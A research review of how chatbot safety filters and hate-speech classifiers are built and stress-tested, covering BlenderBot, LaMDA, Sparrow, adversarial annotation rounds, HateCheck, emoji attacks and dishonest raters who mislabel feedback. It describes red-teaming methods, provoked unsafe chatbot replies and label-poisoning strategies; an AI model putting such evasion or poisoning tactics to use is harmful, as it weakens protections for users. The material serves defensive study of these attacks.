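| Larger version, plus machine-labelled chat | 83.9% | 0.3% |
| Larger version, plus new conversations | 94.4% | 0.3% |
| The same, plus a sensitive-topic classifier | 96.6% | 4.8% |

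The second column of figures matters because a filter that changed the subject every time would score almost perfectly in the first. The filter trained on the new conversations beat the 2019 filter in both columns, so a lower threshold alone can't explain its better results.

With 180 conversations, 94.4% means 170 acceptable replies and 87.2% means 157, a difference that is probably real. The further rise to 96.6% is only four more replies and could easily be chance.

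The topic classifier behind that last rise detected politics, religion, drugs, medical advice, and sex and relationships. Xu and colleagues trained it on Reddit forums devoted to each topic. A toxicity classifier mostly doesn't detect these topics, and their safety classifier flagged only 9.6% of a set of conversations about them. With the topic classifier as its only filter, the bot changed the subject in 8% of ordinary replies, and people clearly preferred the unfiltered bot.

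To measure engagingness, the researchers showed crowdworkers two conversations, each with a different bot, and asked which bot they would rather talk to at length. The bot with the best safety filter won 47% of comparisons against unfiltered BlenderBot, a difference that was not statistically significant. But these were ordinary conversations, in which the filter changed 0.3% of the replies, so the two bots behaved almost identically. The result shows that the filter rarely interferes with small talk, but it is little evidence of how people would like the bot when they wanted to discuss something sensitive.

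The researchers also sent the bot 180 toxic Wikipedia comments as messages. Without a filter, 67.8% of its replies were acceptable. With any of the filters, including the 2019 classifier, about 98% were, so plain abuse was no longer useful for comparing the filters.

The provoked conversations were harder, but the researchers had chosen them in advance. This let them test every system on the same messages, whereas the results of live attacks also depend on the workers' skill and experience. However, nobody attacked the finished system. The test messages had been written to provoke other bots, and a person facing the new filter could have noticed what it blocked and tried something else. A determined attacker would therefore probably make the system fail more than 5.6% of the time.

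Workers talked to filtered bots while the data were being collected, which provides some live evidence for the earlier filters. Raters marked 29.4% of unfiltered BlenderBot's replies as offensive, compared with 22.4% with the 2019 classifier and 9.9% with the newer one. Xu and colleagues caution against using these figures for evaluation, since the workers' experience varied during the collection. Still, the newer classifier reduced the rate by two thirds, which is a large drop given that the workers could adapt.

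In two reported failures, the user only asked a question, and neither exchange contains abusive language. One user asked whether the bot would kill someone if nobody could see, and the bot called it a tough question and said it didn't know if it could. The other asked about its least favourite country, and the bot said it lived in the United States and hated it.

All these attacks were also ordinary conversation. *Robust Safety Classifier for Large Language Models* (2023) points out that earlier robustness studies mainly used attacks in the same format as the original data, but that adding text that makes no sense to a person can also make a chatbot give unsafe replies.

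### Putting the classifier's verdicts into the training data

A separate filter requires the developer to run two models, and anyone who downloads an open chatbot can remove the filter. Xu and colleagues therefore also tried to build safety into the chatbot itself, a method they call "baked-in" safety.

The simplest approach is to run a classifier over the chatbot's training conversations and delete the unsafe ones. But a chatbot trained this way never learns how to respond to abuse, and BlenderBot tended to copy what users wrote. In the baked-in method, the researchers kept the unsafe conversations, but if the classifier flagged either the last message or the reply to it, they replaced the reply with a change of subject. They then trained the chatbot as usual, and it needed no classifier afterwards.

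In tests with a smaller model, a toxicity classifier flagged 6.8% of replies to Reddit conversations after deletion and 0.2% after baking in. The researchers had to control how often the model saw the rewritten examples, because one version trained on too many kept changing the subject in harmless conversations. Using a bland apology as the replacement text made BlenderBot significantly less engaging than the original, but using a change of subject did not.

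After provocation, baking in worked less well than filtering with the same classifier. With the newer classifier, 87.2% of replies were acceptable when it was used as a filter and 75.6% when it was baked in. For the larger version with machine-labelled chat, the figures were 83.9% and 78.3%. On the toxic Wikipedia comments, the baked-in models did slightly better than the filters, with at least 99.4% acceptable replies. They had evidently learned to recognise open abuse but were worse at noticing a provocative question. Xu and colleagues didn't bake in the verdicts of their best classifier, so it is unknown how close that would have come to 94.4%.

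### Replies that are harmful only in context

DiaSafety, a 2021 dataset of context-dependent harm by Sun and colleagues, provided an outside test. It has about 11,000 message-reply pairs from Reddit, public datasets and chatbots. The unsafe replies insult the user indirectly, ignore signs of a mental-health crisis, give medical advice, agree with something toxic, or express a biased opinion.

On this test, Xu and colleagues' classifier reached an unsafe-class F1 of 61.8, and the 2019 conversation classifier reached 55.9. About 45% of the pairs are unsafe, so a program that flagged everything would score around 62. The newer classifier still did better than guessing, because 66% of its flags were right, but it caught only 58.3% of the unsafe replies.

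A failure to understand context explains only part of this, because Xu and colleagues trained their classifier to find offensive language, and medical advice isn't offensive. When Sun and colleagues used Xu's medical-topic classifier for that category instead, recall rose to 75.3%, but precision fell from 65.9% to 56.2% because the topic classifier also flagged replies that told the user to see a doctor.

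A classifier that Sun and colleagues trained on DiaSafety itself scored 84.7, but it was tested on data from the same dataset, which contains some shortcuts. When they trained models to name the kind of harm as well, the average F1 was 84.0 with context and 70.6 from the reply alone. A score of 70.6 would be surprisingly high if the replies really looked harmless by themselves. For medical advice, the reply alone gave 90.9, probably because words about medicines and treatment were enough. Context made a much bigger difference for indirect insults, raising the F1 from 63.0 to 85.2.

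Sun and colleagues also fine-tuned Detoxify, an open toxicity classifier, on their data. It scored 79.0, lower than the model that had no earlier training on toxic comments. They recommend checking first for replies that are offensive on their own, then separately for replies that become unsafe in context.

### Choosing among replies in LaMDA

By 2022, developers of much larger chatbots were also training classifiers on provoked conversations. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) describes a family of Google chatbots with up to 137 billion parameters. For safety training, people held 8,000 conversations with LaMDA, totaling 48,000 turns. Some talked about whatever they liked, some raised sensitive topics, and some tried to provoke unsafe replies.

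Three crowdworkers checked each reply against a list of safety objectives. The list covered hate and profanity, but also medical and financial advice, conspiracy theories and positions on political candidates. A reply counted as safe only if, for every objective, at least two of the three found no violation.

Researchers fine-tuned LaMDA both to write replies and to predict their safety ratings, so the filter did not require a second model. Since LaMDA had already processed the conversation and the reply, the rating took only a few more tokens. The system generated several candidate replies, dropped those whose predicted safety fell below a threshold, and chose the highest-quality reply from the rest. When a reply was dropped, the user would therefore often get a different answer instead of a change of subject.

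Thoppilan and colleagues used the same ratings and quality ratings to reduce 2.5 million turns of training dialogue to 800,000, then trained LaMDA further on the remaining turns. This resembles the deletion method that Xu and colleagues found weaker than baking in, but Thoppilan and colleagues also kept LaMDA's filter.

The safety test used 1,458 turns from adversarial conversations that the researchers had held back from training. Making the model larger improved safety significantly when combined with safety training, but did little without it. LaMDA's replies still fell well short of those crowdworkers wrote for the same conversations. As in the BlenderBot test, the provocations were fixed in advance. Thoppilan and colleagues say that most participants found common problems and missed rare ones, and they suggest rewarding people for finding something new.

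### One rule at a time in Sparrow

In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) had people attack their finished system, Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot with 70 billion parameters that answers questions with the help of web searches. In each attack, a worker saw one rule, such as a ban on threatening statements or on financial advice, tried to make the chatbot break it, and then judged whether it had. Workers succeeded against the final version of Sparrow in 8% of conversations, less often than against the versions without this training.

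Glaese and colleagues also used the attacks to train a rule classifier. Given a conversation and the text of one rule, the classifier estimated the probability that Sparrow had broken that rule. To compare it with a general safety classifier, they collected 1,078 conversations with an earlier chatbot. In about half, workers tried to make the chatbot break a specific rule, and in the rest they tried to elicit any kind of harm.

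Specific rules helped in several ways:

- Workers were more likely to provoke a given kind of violation when they had been told to look for it. Few thought of financial advice unprompted, even though it was on their list of examples.
- Raters agreed more. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.53 for whether a conversation broke any specific rule and 0.37 for whether it broke a general rule against harm.
- The rule classifier scored 0.85 and the general one 0.77 on AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random violation above a random non-violation. With half the training data the scores were 0.81 and 0.69.

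Both classifiers were trained on the same conversations, but the rule classifier output yes or no in response to a written question, while the general classifier had a new output layer trained from scratch. With only a few hundred training conversations, this could explain part of the difference in AUC. General attacks were also useful because at least 19 of those conversations revealed harms that no specific rule covered.

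Sparrow used the classifier to choose among eight candidate replies. Each candidate's score was

score = p × (r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ)^(1/n)

where p lies between 0 and 1 and rises with how much people would be expected to like the reply, and each r is the estimated probability that the reply follows one of the n rules. Because the formula averages over all the rules, a single violation costs surprisingly little. Suppose there are 23 rules, and the classifier is 95% sure that a reply breaks one of them and certain that it follows the rest. The score falls by only about 12%, so a sufficiently likeable reply could still win. LaMDA's threshold would have removed it.

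The researchers also included the classifier's scores in the reward when they trained Sparrow by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from ratings of its own replies. Training only for replies that people preferred made Sparrow break its rules more often. Adding the classifier's scores to the reward reduced violations, as did including adversarial conversations in training, and doing both reduced them most.

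This did not make Sparrow any better protected against attacks on its rules against insults, stereotypes, microaggressions, and medical or legal advice. Glaese and colleagues suggest several reasons, including that web searches often turned up convincing support for a harmful answer, and that they had deliberately collected fewer attacks on these rules to spare the workers who would have had to write and read them.

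## Whether more rounds of attack make a classifier robust in general

The attacks used to test Sparrow, LaMDA and the BlenderBot filter came from people doing the same task as those who had supplied the training data. Good results on such attacks don't show whether a classifier is robust in general or has only learned one group's tricks. Researchers have tried to find out by running more rounds of attack and by testing on text that nobody wrote to fool a classifier. In the results so far, extra rounds help against a fairly wide range of attacks, but they help much less with ordinary posts, and they didn't protect against a kind of attack that the annotators had hardly used.

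### Four rounds with trained annotators

Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from the Worst*, ran four rounds of attacks against hate-speech classifiers. They hired and trained 20 annotators instead of crowdworkers, and two experts in online hate supervised the work. The first target was a RoBERTa model (a successor to BERT) trained on 468,928 entries from 11 public datasets.

Annotators could fool the model with hateful text that it passed or harmless text that it flagged. The hateful and harmless entries therefore came from the same writers, which removes the main shortcut in the 2019 data. The dataset also includes entries that failed to fool the model, so no model is guaranteed to score zero on it.

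From the second round on, half the entries were label-flipping edits. An annotator took an existing entry and changed as little as possible to reverse its correct label. For example, replacing the group under attack with the local council turns a hateful sentence into an ordinary complaint. Other edits negated the attack or quoted it to condemn it. The original and the edit share most of their words, so a classifier that reacts only to a slur or a group's name will get one of them wrong. Annotators wrote the edits without seeing the model's predictions.

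The instructions changed from round to round:

| Round | What annotators did | Entries | Fooled the model | Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrote whatever they thought would work | 11,157 | 54.7% | – |
| 2 | Followed a list of 22 things to try, and wrote edits | 9,996 | 34.3% | 0.82 |
| 3 | Adapted real hateful posts, and wrote edits | 9,950 | 27.8% | 0.55 |
| 4 | Did the same, each concentrating on one group | 10,152 | 27.7% | 0.52 |

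The round-two list covered ten ways of expressing hate that a classifier might miss, such as rhetorical questions, and twelve kinds of harmless text that it might flag, such as swearing or rude remarks about furniture. The final dataset has 41,255 entries, 54% of them hateful.

The share of entries that fooled the model halved, but all of the drop came from the first two retrainings. Vidgen and colleagues argue that the annotators were getting better at the task, so the models improved more than the figures show. This is plausible but hard to check, because half of the annotators joined only for the last four weeks and the instructions kept changing. The original model also did better on the later entries than on the first ones, the reverse of the 2019 pattern.

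The scores below are macro F1, the average of the F1 for hateful entries and the F1 for harmless ones, in percent:

| Training data | Round 1 entries | Round 2 entries | Round 3 entries | Round 4 entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | 44.8 | 54.4 | 66.1 | 60.9 |
| Public datasets and round 1 | 90.2 | 66.1 | 62.9 | 60.9 |
| Public datasets and rounds 1–2 | 91.4 | 77.1 | 77.0 | 74.8 |
| Public datasets and rounds 1–3 | 92.0 | 78.0 | 75.9 | 76.0 |
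| Round 2 alone | 80.7 | 76.5 | 77.4 | 74.9 |

Training on the first round doubled the score on first-round entries but did not improve it on entries from rounds three and four, so the classifier seems to have learned one set of tricks. Training on the second round raised scores on the third and fourth rounds by about 14 points, although nobody had yet written those entries and many of them drew on real posts. About 8,000 training entries from round two were enough to produce this gain without any of the public datasets.

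After that, more data made little difference. Even adding the fourth round's own training entries didn't raise the score on that round's test entries (72.9 with them, 73.9 without, in a comparison that weighted all rounds equally).

So something about round two mattered more than the number of rounds. Round two introduced the list of things to try and the label-flipping edits, and half its entries were hateful, down from 65% in round one. The edits seem a likely cause, but Vidgen and colleagues didn't test these changes separately, so the results can't confirm it.

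### Who wrote the test entries

During round two, Vidgen and colleagues found that their model did well when training and test entries came from the same annotators, but substantially worse when they held out some annotators' work. The model had evidently learned how particular people write, which is a serious risk with so small a team. They then rebuilt the test sets so that about half of each came from annotators absent from the training data. The scores above use these stricter sets, but the other half of each set still came from annotators whose work was in the training data.

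Edits caused another leak. In *To Jev or Not?*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026) found that the released dataset often put an entry in one part and its edit in another. They dropped 14.7% of the training texts because these were edits or near-copies of texts held back for validation or testing. It isn't obvious whether this leak raised or lowered the published scores, since an edit normally has the opposite label to its original.

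Agreement between annotators fell sharply after round two. Implicit abuse, which people find harder to judge, rose from 15% of hateful entries in round two to 29% in round four. The models also misclassified it 46% of the time, compared with 18% for threats. Experts settled the disputed labels, but with an agreement score (alpha) of 0.52, some of the remaining errors are probably entries on which reasonable people differ.

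### From 60% to 95% on HateCheck

The researchers also needed a test that their own annotators hadn't written, so they used *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020). It was designed to show what a hate-speech classifier gets wrong, because a single overall score would hide the cause. HateCheck has 3,728 short test cases, averaging about nine words, in 29 groups that each test one ability. Eighteen groups cover different ways of expressing hate, such as threats, slurs and misspelled abuse. The other eleven contain harmless text that resembles hate, such as "I love immigrants", which can be compared with "I hate immigrants".

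Röttger and colleagues chose which abilities to test by reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 staff at organisations that deal with online hate. They wrote most cases as templates and filled in the names of seven groups of people, so the cases also show whether a classifier protects some groups less well. Five annotators checked every case, and the researchers removed those with unclear labels. They left out humour because people disagree too much about when a joke is hateful.

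Early results were poor. Perspective's score for attacks on identity classified 77% of the cases correctly, but 69% of the cases are hateful, so a program that flagged everything would score 69%. Perspective classified 90% of the hateful cases correctly but only 48% of the harmless ones. On sentences that negate a hateful statement, it was right 3.8% of the time, nearly four years after Hosseini and colleagues had reported the same weakness.

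Vidgen and colleagues' original model scored 60%. The model trained on three rounds of attacks scored 95% and did almost equally well on hateful and harmless cases. This is the paper's strongest result because the test used text from outside the project and also measured false alarms, which the 2019 method had made worse.

However, HateCheck was not a fully independent test. Vidgen and Waseem co-wrote both papers, and the list of things to try in round two targets many of the weaknesses that HateCheck tests. The researchers warn about this overlap and report 21 texts that match HateCheck cases when capitals and punctuation are ignored. That is only 0.05% of the dataset, but entries can resemble a test case without matching it.

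The guidance can't explain most of the rise, because roughly two thirds of it came before annotators had seen the list. At that point, after round one, the model already recognised 91% of the hateful cases and 67% of the harmless ones, or about 84% overall. The later improvement was mostly on harmless cases, where both the list and the edits probably helped.

Röttger and colleagues stress that passing a test shows only that a classifier lacks one particular weakness. The test cases are also short, clear and in English, and someone trying to get past a filter has no reason to write that way.

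### A randomised trial in question answering

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, ran the comparison that the hate-speech study lacks. They randomly assigned crowdworkers to three groups, which wrote questions about the same short Wikipedia passages for the same base pay. One group earned a bonus for each question that the model BERT got wrong, the second earned a bonus for each question that another model, ELECTRA, got wrong, and the third just wrote questions. The researchers then trained models on equal numbers of questions from each group.

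The figures below show the percentage of a RoBERTa model's answers that exactly match the reference answer. The attackers' questions come from the group that attacked BERT.

| Test set | Trained on questions that fooled BERT | Trained on a random sample of attackers' questions | Trained on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier questions written to fool RoBERTa | 21.9 | 21.3 | 12.8 |
| DROP, another adversarial collection | 34.1 | 38.1 | 24.4 |
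| SQuAD, ordinary questions on Wikipedia | 60.0 | 65.4 | 66.4 |
| NewsQA, ordinary questions on news stories | 33.8 | 39.5 | 44.0 |

Training on attacks usually improved results on other people's attacks but worsened them on most other questions. When trained on ordinary questions instead of attacks, BERT scored significantly higher on nine of 12 outside datasets, and more than 10 points higher on six of them.

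One likely reason is that workers stopped asking what the model could already answer. Of the ordinary validation questions, 148 began with "when", compared with only 50 of those that fooled BERT. Training data made up of attacks therefore contained too few of the easy questions that make up most real use. Training on the random sample of attackers' questions generally worked better than training on the successful attacks alone, so keeping only successes, as Dinan and colleagues did, may discard useful examples. Adding the attacks to a larger set of ordinary questions also narrowed the gap on the outside tests.

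These results come from a single round, and defenders of the method could reasonably say that its whole point is to repeat the cycle.

### Twenty rounds on ten paragraphs

Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) tested that reply in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*. Their task was language inference, in which a model reads a paragraph and decides whether a given sentence follows from it. To make many rounds feasible, they used only ten paragraphs and ran about one round a day. Douwe Kiela of Facebook AI Research co-wrote this paper, the question-answering trial and the four-round hate-speech study, so the dispute is not really between rival research groups.

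Three separate groups of crowdworkers each wrote 550 sentences per round for 20 rounds. One group worked without a model, another attacked a model that never changed, and a third attacked a model that the researchers retrained after every round. Other workers checked the labels. For the main test, eight researchers wrote 1,000 sentences about the same paragraphs, without trying to fool any model.

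Ordinary sentences were the best training data for the first four rounds, in line with the question-answering result. After that, models trained on them improved little, while those trained on attacks kept improving. By the end, the model trained on attacks against the updated target reached 84.4% accuracy. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary sentences, which implies that the second model's accuracy was about 79%. People scored 93.2%.

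Attacks on the fixed model also beat ordinary sentences, but by less. The attackers who faced a changing model had to keep finding new ideas, and their sentences were more varied and complex. The labels of these sentences were also harder to predict without the paragraph. A model given only the sentence was right 70% of the time, compared with 75% for ordinary sentences.

Each attack cost about twice as much to collect and check as an ordinary sentence. Wallace and colleagues still consider attacks better value in the long run, because adding more ordinary data had nearly stopped helping. For a small project, ordinary sentences would be the better choice.

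But the 26% figure applies only to new sentences about the same ten paragraphs. On two outside collections, the three final models did about equally well, and no better than the model they had started from. One of those collections comes from the same project as some of the starting model's training data, so there may have been little room to improve on it. Even so, 20 rounds fixed the early disadvantage on ordinary sentences but did not make the models measurably more robust to new material.

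### What carries over to hate speech

Attacks take time to become varied enough to be useful, and this finding seems the most likely to generalize. A few hundred early attacks may mostly target one weakness, and a classifier trained on them can get worse at everything else. The first-round result in the hate-speech study fits this well.

The number of rounds is harder to compare between studies. Vidgen and colleagues collected nearly four times as many entries in four rounds as any group of Wallace's workers wrote in 20, but they retrained their model less often, after about every 10,000 entries rather than every 550. If attackers come up with new ideas mainly when the old ones stop working, smaller and more frequent rounds might produce better data for the same money. Nobody has tested this directly for toxicity.

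Ten paragraphs also give workers a limited amount to write about, and with around 700 training sentences per paragraph, they could eventually cover most of it. Hate speech is harder to cover because new insults and targets keep appearing, and people disagree about what counts as hate.

Paschalides and colleagues ran the closest thing to an outside test for hate speech. They trained DistilBERT, a small version of BERT, on Vidgen's entries after removing the leaked edits, then tested it on other collections. Its macro F1 was 80.3 on Vidgen's test entries and 84.5 on HateCheck. This was the only good transfer they found between collections, and both Vidgen's data and HateCheck contain text that people wrote to probe classifiers. Vidgen's data did not transfer well to two collections of ordinary social-media posts.

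Training on ordinary posts prepared classifiers hardly any better for attacks. DistilBERT models trained on the two collections of ordinary posts scored between 43 and 46 on Vidgen's entries and between 27 and 33 on HateCheck.

The attacks may not explain all of this, because the collections also define hate differently. Vidgen's annotators, for instance, didn't count attacks on people for being white or male as hate. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, which received each collection's definition but no training examples from it, also did worse on the ordinary posts, scoring 77.6 and 68.2 on them compared with 89.7 on Vidgen's entries and 97.6 on HateCheck. A current general-purpose model therefore handles these old attacks better than a small classifier trained on them, although its training data may have included the public test sets. Its low scores on ordinary posts also suggest that much of the difficulty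 comes from the labels, which more rounds of attack wouldn't fix.

### When the attackers turned to emoji

Sending people back to a classifier with a new kind of attack tests its robustness more directly. In *Hatemoji*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) did this with a model trained on all four rounds of the earlier study. They asked ten trained annotators to write entries containing emoji, which had been rare in the training data. Some replaced a group's name with an emoji, for example, or added one that changed the meaning of an otherwise neutral sentence.

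The share of entries that fooled the model rose by 35 percentage points to over 60%, which is higher than in the first round, when the model had not trained on any of these attacks. Training on four rounds of text attacks had given almost no protection against this one.

After the model was trained on about 2,000 entries with emoji, though, the rate at which attacks fooled it fell by 24 points. Its F1 on emoji attacks rose from 0.49 to 0.77, while its F1 on the older text attacks barely changed, from 0.85 to 0.84. Two more rounds brought no further improvement on emoji attacks, where F1 stayed at about 0.76.

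Kirk and colleagues also wrote a separate set of 3,930 simple test cases in the style of HateCheck. Accuracy on these rose from 78% to 88% after one round and then stayed roughly level. On cases where an emoji replaced the name of a group, it rose from 33% to 83%.

The classifier seems to become robust to one kind of attack at a time. At least in this case, a developer who learns of a new kind can make the classifier robust to much of it with little effort and without losing earlier gains. Until then, good results on older attacks are a very poor guide to how the classifier will do on the new kind.

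### Helping annotators find different attacks

If each round covers only what the annotators think of, helping them think of more makes sense. Goldzycher, Röttger and Schneider (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators*, tried this in German. They collected the 10,996 entries in their dataset, GAHD, with seven annotators who worked 30 hours each and two more who joined for the last round.

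The annotators wrote freely in the first round. In the second, they checked machine translations of Vidgen's English entries that the German classifier got wrong. For the third, the researchers ran the classifier on a million newspaper sentences, assuming that newspapers rarely publish hate speech, and annotators checked the sentences it was most confident were hateful. Only 48 of the 3,227 they checked were labelled hateful, so this method found many false alarms with very little effort. In the fourth round, the annotators took entries that were difficult for the classifier and wrote edited versions that flipped the label.

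Training on all four rounds raised macro F1 by 18 to 20 points on GAHD's test entries and on the German part of *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which extends the original tests to ten languages. Performance on ordinary German web comments fell slightly, even though the classifier had trained on such comments too. The German tests aren't fully independent either, because Röttger worked on both projects and any overlap between Vidgen's data and HateCheck carries over through the translated entries.

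To compare the methods, the researchers added just 800 examples from each round to the ordinary training data. On the German HateCheck cases, where the classifier had started at 76.8% accuracy, the changes were:

| Added training examples | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 800 written freely | +2.8 |
| 800 translated attacks | +1.2 |
| 800 newspaper sentences | −2.1 |
| 800 from the edits round | +1.3 |
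| 800 from all four rounds mixed | +9.8 |
| The full training set of 7,701 | +12.2 |

A mixed set of 800 examples gave about four fifths of the benefit of the full set, which is nearly ten times as large. No single method gave nearly as much benefit as the mixed set. This is the best evidence in this line of work that variety matters more than quantity.

The results for individual abilities help explain why. Training on the 800 examples from the edits round raised the classifier's accuracy on negated hate from 24% to 79% but lowered its accuracy on direct threats from 94% to 56%, because it now labeled too little text as hateful. Training on the mixed set gave the same 79% on negated hate and kept accuracy on threats at 87%. Class balance explains some of this, since the translated entries were mostly hateful and the newspaper sentences almost all harmless. But the free writing and the edits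 round were both reasonably balanced, and neither helped much alone.

Label-flipping edits may therefore help less than the English study suggests. They are good at correcting a classifier that flags certain words, but the training data seems to need other kinds of examples as well.

More recent work has kept the English collections mainly as tests. *HateBench* (2025) used Vidgen's entries, HateCheck and the emoji tests to compare eight detectors. For training data, some researchers now use language models to get the variety that Goldzycher and colleagues got from their annotators. *Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection* (2025) addresses the problem that a classifier may link an insult to the group it usually appears with and miss it when someone aims it at another. Training on machine-written posts that balanced the combinations of insult and group improved performance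 on expressions the classifier hadn't seen. *PersonaHate* (2026) describes classifiers trained on posts that language models wrote in the voices of different personas. The best scored an F1 above 70% on three of four outside collections, one of which was also machine-written.

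## Raters who mislabel on purpose and raters who disagree

Most of the raters in these studies were people whom researchers had hired, instructed and checked. A developer could collect far more labels for free from the users of a public chatbot, and the labelled messages would be the kind the classifier will face in use. But some of those users will mislabel messages on purpose. Researchers can catch many of them by looking at all of a person's labels together instead of one message at a time. This method misses people who submit only subtle abuse and mark it safe, and it can exclude honest raters who disagree with the majority.

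### Feedback from a public chatbot

*BlenderBot 3* (2022) describes a chatbot that Meta put on a public website for adults in the United States and planned to keep retraining on its conversations. Users could give any reply a thumbs up or thumbs down and pick a reason for disliking it, such as "off topic" or "inappropriate". Meta's researchers wrote that learning from users this way would need methods robust to adversarial behaviour.

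In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) analysed 227,637 of the conversations and counted about a quarter as adversarial, meaning a safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of the messages in each.

People can give false labels without intending to deceive. Some users click carelessly, and others want the chatbot to misbehave. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reproduces a real conversation in which a user got around a chatbot's safety training and then praised its replies. The praise was probably sincere, but a system that used it as a safety label would wrongly learn that the replies were safe.

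### Simulated raters

Nobody knows which real users lied, so Ju and colleagues built SafetyMix, a benchmark with imaginary users, and chose which of them lie. They took ordinary insults, attacks and safe messages from the 2019 data, whose correct labels they knew, and assigned about ten to each user. A training set has only 200 messages, or about 20 users, because more data would have made the task too easy to show differences between methods.

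In the main tests, half the users are honest and half belong to one of six dishonest or careless types. Label-flippers, the basic trolls, mislabel 80% of their messages, and master trolls do the same with hard messages. Gaslight trolls mark subtle abuse as safe. The other three types mark everything as safe, mark everything as unsafe, or label 80% of their messages at random.

When half the users flip 80% of their labels, 40% of all labels in the training set are false.

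### Filtering by message and by user

The filters all start with cross-validation. The researchers split the training messages into several parts, set one part aside, train a model on the rest and have it classify the part they set aside. They repeat this for each part, so that every message gets a prediction from a model that never saw its label. The filters then use the predictions in different ways:

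1. **By message.** If the prediction and the user's label disagree, delete the message or flip its label.
2. **By user.** If a user disagrees with the predictions on more than a set fraction of messages, delete everything from that user.
3. **By user, then by message.** Delete the worst users entirely, then delete individual messages from the remaining users if the label and prediction disagree.
4. **By a combined score.** Score each message partly on its own label and partly on the user's other labels, and delete messages with low scores.

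In every case, they then train a new classifier on the corrected data. The combined score for a message x is

score(x) = α f(x) + (1 − α) g(the user's other messages)

f(x) = yp + (1 − y)(1 − p)

Here y is 1 if the user marked the message unsafe and 0 if they marked it safe, and p is the model's estimated probability that it is unsafe. So f is the probability the model gives to the user's label, and g is the average of f over the user's other messages.

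Suppose a user marks a message unsafe and the model gives it a 0.6 probability of being unsafe, so f is 0.6. With a cut-off of 0.5, the label looks acceptable on f alone. But if the user's other messages average only 0.2 and α is 0.5, the score is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4, and the filter would delete the message. If the user's other messages averaged 0.9, the same message would score 0.75 and stay.

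The researchers also tested soft bootstrapping, an older method that deletes no data. It trains the classifier on a mix of the user's label and the classifier's own current prediction, so a label has less influence if the classifier gives it a low probability.

### How well the filters worked

The test set was 1,000 ordinary messages with correct labels. The error rates below, in percent, give safe and unsafe messages equal weight, so a classifier that labeled every message safe would score 50. The last column shows the error rates when the researchers used their knowledge of who was dishonest to remove the bad data perfectly.

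| Other half of the users | No filter | By message (delete) | Soft bootstrapping | By user | By user, then message | Combined score | Perfect removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest too | 4 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Flip labels | 31 | 19 | 24 | 23 | 12 | 15 | 8 |
| Flip labels on hard messages | 29 | 18 | 28 | 23 | 11 | 14 | 5 |
| Mark everything safe | 21 | 20 | 16 | 20 | 10 | 17 | 6 |
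| Mark everything unsafe | 22 | 21 | 19 | 21 | 10 | 21 | 5 |
| Label carelessly | 16 | 8 | 19 | 13 | 8 | 9 | 6 |
| Mark subtle abuse safe | 21 | 31 | 21 | 38 | 28 | 30 | 5 |

Users who flipped labels raised the error rate from 4% to 31%. Deleting suspicious messages one at a time lowered it to 19%, and flipping their labels lowered it to 23%. Deleting bad users and then bad messages worked best, lowering it to 12%, compared with 8% for perfect removal.

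The user's record helps because a single prediction is unreliable, especially from a model trained on data where 40% of the labels are false. Ten labels from the same person give a much clearer signal. But deleting all of a user's labels was rather wasteful as the only method, since even a label-flipper gets one label in five right.

Against ordinary label-flippers, the best filter found 83% of the bad messages, but only 54% of the messages it deleted were bad. That loss matters in a set of only 200 messages, but the filter was still worth using here. When everyone was honest, it raised the error rate only from 4% to 5%.

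Half the users being dishonest is an extreme case, and 20 users is a tiny number. The simulated dishonest users also don't adapt. A real dishonest user could label most messages correctly to build a good record, or spread false labels over many accounts so that none looked suspicious.

### Subtle abuse marked as safe

Against users who submitted only subtle abuse and marked it safe, every filter that deleted messages or users made the classifier worse. The error rate was 21% with no filter, between 28% and 38% with one of these filters, and 21% with soft bootstrapping.

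The filters rely on a model trained on the same corrupted data. Honest users in this test submit only ordinary messages, so every subtle insult in the training set has a false label. The model learns that such messages are safe, and its predictions match the dishonest users' labels. When an honest user marks something unsafe, the model is more likely to predict the opposite, and the filter deletes the honest label. The message-by-message filter found only 12% of the bad messages, and 71% of what it deleted was good.

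This explanation doesn't fit every result. Filtering by user had the highest error rate of all, 38%, even though it removed 63% of the bad messages and no good ones. That should have helped, as perfect removal did. Ju and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy, and they chose the filter's settings using only 24 validation messages, which came from the same mix of users.

They consider this kind of attacker realistic, and it is the one that matters most for adversarial data. A developer who invites the public to find messages that the classifier misses is asking for subtly abusive messages. The filters have no independent information about those messages, so the developer would probably need some labels from people they trust.

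### What BlenderBot 3's users did

Ju and colleagues also tried filtering on 527 messages from 81 real BlenderBot 3 conversations. Three crowdworkers judged whether each message was a good response, and the filters had to find the bad ones. The researchers scored the messages with an existing safety classifier from 2019 instead of training a model on users' labels. Taking the user's other messages into account again worked better than judging each message alone.

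This shows that people who write one bad message tend to write others. But the users didn't label anything in this test, so it doesn't show whether the filter can find false labels.

The 2023 BlenderBot study did use real labels. It trained classifiers to predict whether people would consider a reply good, either on 94,428 thumbs up and thumbs down from users, on labels from crowdworkers, or on both. It filtered the users' feedback by user, as in SafetyMix. The first score below is accuracy on replies that three crowdworkers had labelled unanimously, and the second is accuracy at telling safe messages from unsafe ones.

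| Training data | Good or bad reply | Safe or unsafe message |
|---|---|---|
| Users' feedback | 80.7% | 79.4% |
| Users' feedback, filtered | 82.0% | 79.7% |
| 22,928 crowdworker labels | 88.8% | 90.4% |
| Crowdworker labels and filtered feedback | 89.2% | 87.6% |
| Crowdworker labels, users' feedback and older safety datasets | 87.5% | 98.2% |

Filtering the free feedback improved the classifier by 1.3 points, far less than in the simulation. Paying for a quarter as many labels improved it by about 8 points. Adding the filtered feedback to the crowdworkers' labels made the classifier slightly better at recognising good replies but nearly 3 points worse at recognising unsafe messages.

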